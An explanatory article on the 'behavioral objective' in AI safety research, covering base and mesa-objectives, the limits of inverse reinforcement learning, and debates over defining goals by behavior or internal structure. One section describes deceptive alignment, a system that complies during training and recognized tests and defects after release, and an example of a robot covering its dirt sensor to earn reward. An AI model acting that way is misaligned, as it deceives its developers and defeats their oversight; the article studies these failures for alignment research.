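# The behavioral objective: the goal a system's behavior appears to pursue

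## What the behavioral objective is, and how it differs from the base objective and the mesa-objective

The behavioral objective of a system is the goal it appears to pursue, as an observer would infer it from the system's behavior. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term in AI safety research to distinguish this goal from two other things that talk of "what an AI wants" tends to confuse with it. The base objective is the standard by which training selected the system. The mesa-objective is the goal, if there is one, that the system represents internally and uses to choose its actions. All three can coincide, but it may be impossible to tell whether they do while the system stays in familiar surroundings.

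### Training, policies and rewards

Most of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly takes an action in an environment and receives an observation. A *policy* is the rule that determines the agent's action in each situation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from the agent's past actions and observations to a probability for each possible next action. A *reward function* assigns a number to states or actions, and training pushes the policy toward actions that collect more reward over time.

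Training a neural network means adjusting its numerical parameters to improve a chosen score. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to fitting a curve through data points by choosing a form with adjustable parameters, defining a cost function, and tuning the parameters to make the cost small. A network can reach a low cost by memorizing its training data, so practitioners check it on separate test data. But test data from the same source as the training data cannot show how the network will behave under *distributional shift*, when the situations it meets later differ from those it was trained on.

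Reinforcement learning learns a policy from a reward function. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) as inferring a reward function from demonstrated behavior. The classic statement of the problem, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes the observed behavior is optimal for the reward function the observer is trying to find.

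### Three objectives and what fixes each

Training is a search through possible parameter settings for ones that score well, so Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer*. The *base objective* is the criterion it uses to select among possible models. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected total reward, which the designers define by writing the reward function or training a separate model to supply one. The base objective may or may not capture the *intended goal*, which is what the designers want the system to do.

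Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A trained model usually doesn't meet this definition. Training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the classifier doesn't generally search for anything when it labels a picture. A network could, however, learn to predict the results of several plans and pick the one it ranks highest. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a *mesa-optimizer*, using "mesa" as an opposite to "meta", and call the objective it uses in its search its *mesa-objective*.

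The mesa-objective is whatever internal search criterion happened to produce good outputs during training. Programmers don't specify it, and a model that does no search doesn't have one.

The 2019 paper defines the behavioral objective informally as the objective a system's behavior appears to optimize, and more formally as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover. Under both definitions, it depends only on behavior, so two systems that act alike in every situation have the same behavioral objective even if they work differently inside. The formal definition depends heavily on what "perfect" means, but the paper does not specify how such a method would choose between reward functions that fit the behavior equally well.

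### The reward-result gap

The formal definition builds on an idea from Leike and colleagues' work on reward modeling. In reward modeling, a reward model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, and an agent then learns to score well on that model. Even if the reward model is exactly right, the agent may fail to do what it rewards. Leike and colleagues call this the *reward-result gap*, and define it as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover from the agent's policy. The recovered function is the one the agent "seems to be optimizing".

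They list many causes:

- rewards that are too rare, badly shaped, or of the wrong order of magnitude
- training that stalls early because of poor settings
- too little exploration, which can keep even provably Bayes-optimal agents from reaching the best policy
- unintended behavior while the agent is still learning
- an outside change in the states the agent meets, or inputs that an adversary has crafted

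A reward-result gap can result from a failure of learning. For example, a robot arm whose training stalled halfway might drop every second cup, but it has not acquired the goal of dropping cups. An inverse reinforcement learning method that assumes optimal behavior would still have to return a reward function under which dropping half the cups is ideal. A reward-result gap alone is therefore weak evidence that a system has a goal of its own.

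Hubinger and colleagues describe the gap as one between the base objective and the behavioral objective. A misaligned mesa-optimizer is one of several sources of this gap, because its mesa-objective differs from the base objective and causes the behavioral objective to differ from the base objective as well. They call the task of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the *inner alignment problem*. The *outer alignment problem* is the task of making the base objective match the intended goal.

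At one point they also paraphrase the reward-result gap as the difference between what a learned algorithm is observed to do and what its programmers want. This is looser than the 2018 definition, and the two can give different results. If designers reward a cleaning robot whenever its dirt sensor reads zero, and the robot learns to cover the sensor, its behavior fits the base objective exactly. There is then no reward-result gap under the 2018 definition, but there is one under the paraphrase, because the programmers wanted a clean floor and the floor is still dirty.

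### Bottle caps

Nothing in the definition of a behavioral objective requires an internal search, or even moving parts. Hubinger and colleagues accept that arguably any system has one, bricks and bottle caps included. (Their glossary is narrower and defines the term only for optimizers. The broader reading is the more useful one, because an observer often does not know whether a system is an optimizer.)

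The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan argued against defining an optimizer as a system that makes some quantity much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap fits this definition because it keeps water in the bottle, but it is just a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing. Filan thought one could easily reply that "rigid object of a certain shape" is simply a shorter description of the cap, so he added a second example. His liver fits the definition with respect to his bank balance, since without it he would be dead and earning nothing, yet it still seems wrong to call the liver a bank-balance optimizer. He concluded that a good definition should look at a system's internal algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues took that view of optimizers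 and mesa-objectives, but defined the behavioral objective without reference to a system's internals.

What, then, is the behavioral objective of a bottle cap? It may be only the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The same construction works for any deterministic policy $\pi$. Define a reward function

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

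where $s$ is the situation and $a$ the action. A system that follows $\pi$ earns 1 at every step, which is the most anyone could earn, so its behavior is optimal for $R_\pi$. This holds whatever $\pi$ is. It also tells an observer nothing, because writing down $R_\pi$ requires already knowing what the system does in every situation. Hubinger and colleagues call such an objective neither interesting nor useful. A behavioral objective earns its keep when it is much simpler than the behavior it summarizes and predicts what the system will do somewhere new.

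A footnote in the 2019 paper cites page 6 of Leike and colleagues for the formal construction of this trivial objective. The construction there is related but has another purpose. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which an agent behaves as its user intends and avoids a list of known safety problems. If $H$ is not empty, some reward function exists whose optimal policies always produce behavior from $H$. A trivial example rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. This existence proof is meant to show that reward modeling has a correct reward function to aim at. Getting the bottle cap's objective requires replacing $H$ with the histories the system actually produces, a step Leike and colleagues do not take. Because the construction works for both aligned behavior and a bottle cap, it gives no information about either.

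### The maze with red doors

Hubinger and colleagues use an agent that learns to navigate mazes to illustrate the mismatch they worry about. The base objective is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" give the same score in every training maze. Then the agent enters mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It might go to the blue doors, navigate just as skillfully to the red objects, or fail to generalize at all.

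The two main outcomes concern agents with mesa-objectives. Adding two models that act on learned habits, without internal search, shows how the behavioral objective, base objective, and mesa-objective differ.

| Model | Base objective | Mesa-objective | Behavioral objective while doors are red | Behavioral objective once doors are blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for routes to doors | Reach a door | Reach a door | "Reach a door" and "reach something red" both fit | Reach a door |
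| Searches for routes to red things | Reach a door | Reach something red | Both fit | Reach something red |
| Habit of heading for any red patch | Reach a door | None | Both fit | Reach something red |
| Habit tied to the exact look of a red door | Reach a door | None | Both fit | It wanders; perhaps only "act as it in fact acts" |

The base objective is the same in every row, and repainting the doors changes neither it nor any model's policy. Perfect IRL works from the whole policy, including what the model would do in mazes it has not yet seen, so strictly speaking each model already had its behavioral objective before the repainting. An observer who saw only the red-door mazes had too little evidence to identify it.

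The second and third models go to the same places for different internal reasons. Only one of them has a mesa-objective, and we can't tell which by watching them in these mazes. Both are examples of what researchers now call *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system still acts competently after a distributional shift, but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained to pursue. Later experiments produced goal misgeneralization in the video game CoinRun.

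### Which objective drives behavior

Hubinger and colleagues make a stronger claim about mesa-optimizers, that the mesa-objective, not the base objective, determines the behavioral objective. Once training ends, the reward function is no longer used to compute the model's actions. A mesa-optimizer chooses them by searching for actions that score well on its mesa-objective, so its behavior follows the mesa-objective, and the behavioral objective is inferred from that behavior. The base objective still influenced which model training kept, but this guarantees that behavior agrees with the base objective only where training tested for it. After a distributional shift, they expect behavior to track the mesa-objective more reliably than the base objective.

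They write the relationship as a pair of nested optimizations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy the model computes. Training chooses $\theta$ by scoring the policy. It does not score the mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$, which appears only in the second expression.

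So training can leave the mesa-objective undecided even when its rewards are informative. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp. But a mesa-optimizer for button presses and one for lamp light both press the button as often as they can, and training selects on behavior, so it doesn't favor either one. Even if the mesa-objective determines the behavior, an observer cannot infer a single mesa-objective from this behavior.

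The argument depends on two assumptions. The first, which the paper states in a footnote, is that internal search gives a system enough structure for its behavior to show a coherent objective. The paper calls this reasonable but adds that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence. The second, which is built into the formula, is that the mesa-optimizer finds the *best* policy for its objective.

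The paper's own examples put pressure on the second assumption. One is a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It cleans the room well. To an observer who does not know about the false belief, its behavioral objective is a clean room. The mesa-objective has produced that behavior only in combination with a mistake, and if the robot's model of the world improves, the cleaning stops. (A mesa-optimizer that behaves well in training only to avoid modification, which the authors call deceptively aligned, is a more worrying way for behavior to mislead.)

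In 2019 all of this was hypothetical. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) present a real mesa-optimizer, a network trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They found its plans in 59 channels of its internal memory. Wiping the contents of those channels cut the rate at which it solved puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for wiping 37 channels outside the plan. Their evidence that the network plans is strong, but their evidence that it has an explicit objective is somewhat weaker. They credit it with a learned value function, but in their fuller account they write that the plan activations "bear similarities to an internal value function" and differ from a typical one in several important ways.

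The network's training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, so the base objective favors short solutions, and in ordinary play the network seems to favor them too. But the values that Taufeeque and colleagues read from the plan channels do not track plan length. The network usually chooses short plans because it extends its plans a few squares at a time and settles on the first one to connect a box to a target. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly built paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares from completion. It took the longer path. When they left the longer path three squares from completion and the shorter one two, it took the shorter one.

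The network's apparent preference for short routes thus comes from how it searches, not from the criterion it uses to value plans. This counts against the claim that the mesa-objective alone determines the behavioral objective, even if Taufeeque and colleagues regard this mismatch as benign. They could expose it because they knew where the network stored its plans and could write to them. They consider it an open question whether modern AI agents have an internally optimized goal at all.

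## Whether behavior can determine an objective

Hubinger and colleagues formally define the behavioral objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover. This definition doesn't single out one objective, because a system's behavior always fits more than one reward function. If the observer can put the system in any environment and assume it always acts optimally, almost all of this ambiguity disappears. If the observer assumes nothing about how rational the system is, its behavior fits every possible reward function.

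### When a reward function fits a policy

Ng and Russell, who posed the IRL problem in 2000, also gave a test for whether a reward function explains a policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it for an environment with $d$ states, where arriving in state $s$ pays $R(s)$. Write the $d$ rewards as a column of numbers, $R$. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ exactly when

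$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

- $P_a$ is a $d \times d$ table of probabilities. Its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the chance that action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$.
- $P_\pi$ is the same kind of table for an agent that follows $\pi$. Its row for $s$ comes from the table of whichever action $\pi$ picks there.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much.
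- $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a column of numbers unchanged.

The inverse equals $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, so multiplying it by $R$ gives the total discounted reward that an agent following $\pi$ collects from each state. Applying $P_\pi$ to these totals gives the total the agent can expect after its usual action, and applying $P_a$ gives the total it can expect after taking $a$ once and then returning to $\pi$. The condition therefore holds when no single departure from $\pi$ would increase the expected total in any state.

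These are inequalities, so the rewards that satisfy them usually fill a region, and the observer can change the rewards slightly without leaving it. The region always contains the constant reward. If every state gives a reward of $c$, the total from every state is $c/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the agent does, so the left side is exactly 0 and any behavior is optimal.

### Ambiguity that experiments can and cannot remove

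Amin and Singh separate the ambiguity into two kinds. The first, *representational unidentifiability*, covers differences between rewards that no behavior could reveal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only in scale and shift, so they create the same incentives. This kind also includes the constant reward, which makes every policy optimal in any environment. Amin and Singh therefore ask an IRL method to recover the reward only up to scale and shift, and only when the true reward isn't constant.

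*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions would lead to different behavior in some environment, but the observer has not seen the agent act there. For example, suppose an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to square $x$. Only $x$ may give a reward, or square $y$ may also give a small one, with the agent passing through $y$ whenever a shortest path to $x$ allows. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. If the agent goes to $y$ instead when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, then $y$ also gives a reward, and the distances show roughly how it compares with the reward at $x$.

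Behavior in a single environment can leave much of the objective undetermined. In simulations on 10-by-10 grids, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest nothing. They tried to recover these rewards from one maze at a time, using 100 random mazes and several settings of a standard method. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the error on the worst square averaged more than 5. The choice of environment also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives two grid layouts with the same kinds of squares. A reward learned in one layout works in both, but a reward learned only in the other can fail in the first.

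### A worked example

Suppose an observer places the maze agent from the previous section, which met only red doors in training, at a junction with two exits. Each exit leads to a room where the agent then stays. The possible rooms are a dead end, a red door, a blue door and a red box. Staying in a room with reward $R$ per step gives a total discounted reward of $R/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for every room, so the Ng–Russell condition reduces to comparing the rewards of the two rooms.

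Given a choice between the red door and the dead end, the agent goes to the red door. This rules out every reward function that gives more reward for the dead end. If the agent isn't indifferent between the two, the observer can choose a reward scale on which the dead end is worth 0 and the red door is worth 1.

Given a choice between a blue door and a red box, the agent goes to the box, so its objective must reward reaching the box at least as much as reaching the blue door. This rules out "reach a door", but "reach something red" still fits.

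**The box for certain, or a gamble.** The gamble leads to the red door with probability $p$ and to the dead end otherwise. The agent takes the box while $p$ is low and switches to the gamble at, say, $p = 0.6$. At the switching point both options are worth the same:

$$R_{\text{box}} = 0.6 \, R_{\text{red door}} + 0.4 \, R_{\text{dead end}} = 0.6.$$

The switching value equals $(R_{\text{box}} - R_{\text{dead end}})/(R_{\text{red door}} - R_{\text{dead end}})$ in any units. An agent whose only objective was to reach something red would take the box at every $p$ below 1, so that candidate is ruled out as well.

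| Candidate reward | Dead end | Red door | Blue door | Red box | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a dead end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Choosing the red door |
| Reach a door | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Choosing the box over the blue door |
| Reach something red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Switching at 0.6 |
| 0.6 for red plus 0.4 for a door | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Nothing |
| The same in other units | 10 | 30 | 18 | 22 | Nothing |
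| Constant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Nothing |

The blue door's value is still loose. Any number up to 0.6 fits, and the observer would need another gamble to fix it.

### The omnipotent experimenter

Amin and Singh show how to do this for all states at once. Their "omnipotent experimenter" can set any transition probabilities but cannot change the states. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state. Each such experiment compares $d/2$ pairs and halves the number of candidates for the best state, so about $\log_2 d$ experiments find it. Finding the worst state takes about the same number again. In every remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble on the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds by binary search.

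The number of experiments needed to find every reward to within $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1, grows at most in proportion to $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001, it is about 30. Under these conditions, perfect IRL has a clear meaning, and it returns the reward up to scale and shift.

The conditions are demanding, though. The states must form a fixed, finite list that the experimenter knows in advance. If the agent responds to how brightly a door is lit but the list does not record brightness, no sequence of experiments on that list will recover this preference.

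Rewards are also assumed to depend on states only. This assumption excludes the bottle cap's trivial objective, which rewards actions. Allowing rewards for actions brings back an ambiguity called *potential shaping*, which assigns each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path these additions cancel, except for a term at the start that the agent can't influence. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that, however much data the observer has, behavior in one environment identifies such rewards only up to shaping, with the shaping term averaged over possible next states. The proof concerns agents that are optimal apart from a fixed degree of randomness.

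Finally, Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment the experimenter invents. A trained network placed in a maze with rearranged exits would probably navigate it badly. Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for an observer to have unlimited control over the environment, and they give a method for choosing well from a restricted set of environments.

### Rationality as a second unknown

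Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They describe an agent by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is its reward function and the *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so more observation cannot help.

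Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ gives $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ return $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behavior alone therefore excludes no reward function. This matters for an assistant that tries to serve a person whose reward function it doesn't know. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best achievable result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

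Most of these pairs are absurd, and one might hope to discard them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's Lemma 6 lists three absurd pairs that are also simple:

- $(p_\pi, 0)$ combines a planner that always returns $\pi$ with a reward of zero everywhere. The agent has no preferences and acts as it does anyway.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$ combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the bottle cap's trivial objective, which rewards doing whatever $\pi$ does.
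- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ combines an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward. The agent gets the worst available score at every step.

All three explain the policy perfectly, so an observer needs some reason to prefer another answer.

Simplicity does not supply one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair, and add an instruction that applies the planner to the reward. The output is $\pi$, and a few more instructions turn $\pi$ into each of the three pairs above. So each is at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair. (How slightly depends on the programming language. One could rig a language to make the right answer shortest, so they restrict the claim to languages that express these basic steps briefly.)

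They then argue that the pair people would find reasonable is much longer, because it has to specify exactly how a person errs. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to reproduce such details.

This part of the argument is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The shortest program for a person's behavior also has to reproduce the effects of the person's biases. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward, that program might well use them. Armstrong and Mindermann's best reply is that a reasonable pair of planner and reward also classifies some behavior as error. People disagree across cultures about what counts as error, and the same person may change their mind, so this information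 is hard to find in the behavior itself.

A problem with signs remains even if the conjecture is false. Maximizing $R$ and minimizing $-R$ are the same thing:

$$\arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = \arg\min_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-R(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose an agent in the maze minimizes a reward of 0 for the dead end, −1 for the red door, −0.4 for the blue door and −0.6 for the box. It goes to the red door, prefers the box to the blue door, and switches to the gamble at 0.6, just like the original agent. The omnipotent experimenter could run every experiment and still return $R$ or $-R$, depending on whether they had assumed that the agent maximizes or minimizes reward. The two descriptions differ only in the sign of the reward and in whether the agent maximizes or minimizes it, which gives little basis for deciding whether a system is pursuing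 an outcome or failing to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. People routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. One is that failing to reach a goal doesn't show that the agent wanted to fail. An engineer relies on this assumption when calling the half-trained robot arm clumsy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) recovers a set of possible rewards from several imperfect demonstrators of differing skill, but treating the demonstrators as more or less skilled already assumes something about their planners.

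The formal definition of the behavioral objective is therefore incomplete until someone specifies a planner.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, IRL researchers fix a planner, which they call a *behavioral model*. The common ones are perfect optimality and two forms of noisy optimality. Under the *Boltzmann-rational* model, for instance, an agent takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's long-run value. No such model describes people exactly, and there is no obvious reason to expect one to describe a trained network exactly. This raises the question of how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward is useless.

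Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that an observer who models the agent as optimal has no guarantee of inferring a correct reward if that model is wrong in any way. An observer who models the agent as Boltzmann-rational will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies, as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Neither model guarantees a correct result if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities.

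Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct reward. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two rewards are almost unrelated.

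Potential shaping explains why. Shaping a reward with the agent's own discount $\gamma_2$ leaves its behavior unchanged, so the observer cannot detect the shaping. If the observer then evaluates the shaped reward with a different discount $\gamma_1$, the additions no longer cancel and a term remains:

$$(\gamma_2 - \gamma_1)\sum_t \gamma_1^t \, \Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

Since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, this term can outweigh the rest of the reward even if the discounts differ by only 0.001.

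Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging, because agents with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. Suppose one Boltzmann-rational agent values red over blue by 0.01, and another values blue over red by the same amount. With a noise parameter of 1, the first chooses red 50.25% of the time and the second chooses it 49.75% of the time.

These are worst-case results, and restricting the reward functions considered might avoid some of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also point to experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioral model caused large errors, but a less wrong one caused smaller errors. So IRL may often work tolerably well, but an observer can't assume that a plausible reward function it produces is accurate.

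### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Perfect IRL uses the whole policy, but real observers watch a system in some environments and want to predict its behavior in others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much these observers can predict. It assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment.

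One example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximize the chance of recovery. In the training data, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Doctors then want to use the system on patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond once their blood pressure changed, so treatment 1 may not be the better choice. One model that fits the data gives treatment 1 a success rate of 0.8 and treatment 0 a rate of 0.2. Another fits equally well but gives treatment 1 a rate of 0.4 and treatment 0 a rate of 0.8. An observer who knows the AI's goal exactly therefore still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

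The AI might estimate the advantage of treatment 1 at anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the exact condition under which such a range rules out a decision, and the condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were common in training. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had had that blood pressure, with the same results among them, the whole range would have been above zero and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range. But if the agent knows only that something about the environment has changed, and not how, an observer can't rule out any decision from its past behavior.

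All of this assumes that the observer knows what the agent is maximizing. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a proxy for the intended goal, citing Hubinger and colleagues' work on inner alignment. Suppose that when a patient recovers by the official measure, the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The range then widens to −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, it widens to −1 to 1, which covers every possible value.

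## Whether goals should be defined by behavior or by internal structure

To infer a goal from behavior, an observer has to assume something about how the system turns goals into actions, and cannot learn this from the behavior alone. One response is to look inside the system, since researchers can read a trained network's parameters even when they cannot yet interpret them. Another is to treat goals as descriptions of a system and judge them by how well they predict what it does. Both sides mostly accept that inspecting a system helps predict its behavior, but they disagree about whether two systems that always act alike could have different goals.

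### The 2019 exchange

When the 2019 paper appeared online, Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, commented that he was not convinced the distinction between the mesa-objective and the behavioral objective was real or important. His argument relied on the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. A tree behaves as if it were trying to soak up sun, and this description predicts how it grows. On Everitt's reading of Dennett, it doesn't matter whether the tree or the evolution that produced it did the computing.

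His second example was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate how much reward will follow each available action. Once trained to play a game, it picks the action with the highest estimate, without searching through future moves. It acts as if it wanted a high score, and will keep doing so in new situations as long as its estimates stay accurate.

Everitt also doubted that a mesa-objective predicts behavior better after a distributional shift. Suppose an agent plans by simulating its options in a learned model of the world and ranking them by expected reward. If the model works only in situations like those in training, the agent's plans elsewhere may be useless, and knowing what it is trying to maximize will be little help in predicting what it does.

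Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, agreed about this agent but thought the example supported his side. Describing any system as an agent with an objective is a simplification that fails in places. Someone who knows that the system evaluates X internally and acts on the result can expect the description to fail where the evaluation isn't properly connected to the rest of the system, such as when the world model is bad. Someone who knows only that the system looks as if it optimizes X doesn't know why the description works, so they can't tell when it will stop working.

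He was less sure about the DQN. Picking the highest of several estimates is a rudimentary kind of optimization, and the estimates arguably represent the network's objective. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), by contrast, adjusts a policy directly and doesn't require it to represent an objective. Everitt accepted that PPO might have been a better example.

Mikulik's reply makes a good case for studying internal structure, but it doesn't show that goals have to be defined by that structure. The Sokoban network illustrates the difference. Researchers could get it to choose a longer path because they knew how its plans grew, and knowing only its objective would not have been enough.

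Mikulik later said in another discussion that he was happy to drop part of the original position, the claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers. He wanted to keep the claim that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward that selected it, and he thought this claim made sense even under the intentional stance. But he didn't think goals were only a matter of interpretation, because neuroscientists can study the brain processes that play the role of goals, and people experience their own motivations directly.

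### Playing along and then defecting

The choice of definition seems to matter most for *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned system has a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective, and it expects training to modify it if the difference shows. It therefore does what the base objective rewards while it believes it is in training.

Suppose a system that runs a factory wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it pursued this goal openly during training, it might make ten before its developers changed it. It will therefore behave well until release, because that way it can make a million.

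One commenter on the 2019 post suggested that distinguishing the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective would help here, because such a system tries to have a behavioral objective close to the base objective. Mikulik replied that this was only partly true. He pointed out that a system whose behavioral objective is to maximize paperclips could cooperate with training at first and turn against it later, while keeping that objective throughout. Perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would take both phases into account, and the paperclip goal explains both. The base objective explains the behavior during training equally well, but only because the observer hasn't yet seen the later behavior.

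Under a behavioral definition, the system can therefore count as misaligned from the start, but the developers can't use the definition to find this out in time. Further tests help only if the system can't distinguish them from release, because it will behave as it does in training whenever it recognizes a test.

### Hubinger's 2020 definitions

Hubinger preferred a mechanistic definition of an optimizer, and on the podcast AXRP (2021) he contrasted it with approaches such as the intentional stance. But in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), which explains how the field's main terms fit together, he based three of them on the behavioral objective.

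| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's *behavioral* objective is impact aligned with humans |
| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's *behavioral* objective is impact aligned with the base objective |
| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its *behavioral* objective even after a distributional shift |
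| Inner alignment | The optimal policy for a mesa-optimizer's *mesa-objective* is impact aligned with the base objective |
| Outer alignment | Every model that performs optimally on the base objective, given perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned |

He drew three implications:

- Inner alignment gives objective robustness, because a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective should match its mesa-objective.
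- Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment.
- Intent alignment and capability robustness together give impact alignment.

Objective robustness does not imply inner alignment, because a model that does no internal search can be objective robust even though it has no mesa-objective to align. Hubinger classed deceptive alignment as a failure of inner alignment if deception requires a mesa-optimizer, and otherwise as a failure of objective robustness.

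The maze agent that heads for red objects after someone repaints the doors blue still navigates well, so it is capability robust but not objective robust. The agent that wanders after the same change is harder to classify, because calling it incompetent assumes it is still trying to reach a door.

A later review of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* found a similar difficulty with the third implication. The reviewer's example is an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds an AI that causes a catastrophe. Because her intentions are good but the outcome is catastrophic, Hubinger's scheme implies that she lacks capability robustness, but the reviewer could not see in what sense she does.

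### Koch and Langosco's dilemma

In June 2021 Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, who were studying trained agents that competently pursued the wrong goal, argued that these definitions have problems under every reading of "behavioral objective". Their objection covers three cases.

If perfect IRL has unlimited data and assumes that whatever the system does is optimal, the objective it recovers will probably just re-encode the policy. No system can then perform badly on its own behavioral objective. The wandering agent counts as fully capable at wandering, and every failure counts as a failure of objective robustness. The objective is also redundant, because an observer who knows what the system would do in every situation already knows whether it is safe.

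With unlimited data, correcting for the system's biases might bring the recovered objective closer to what the system is trying to do, and the system could then fail at that objective. But the observer needs a standard for telling a bias from a strange preference. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior cannot supply this normative assumption.

Many objectives fit the limited behavior an observer has seen, but they imply different behavior in new situations, which are the ones the observer wanted to predict.

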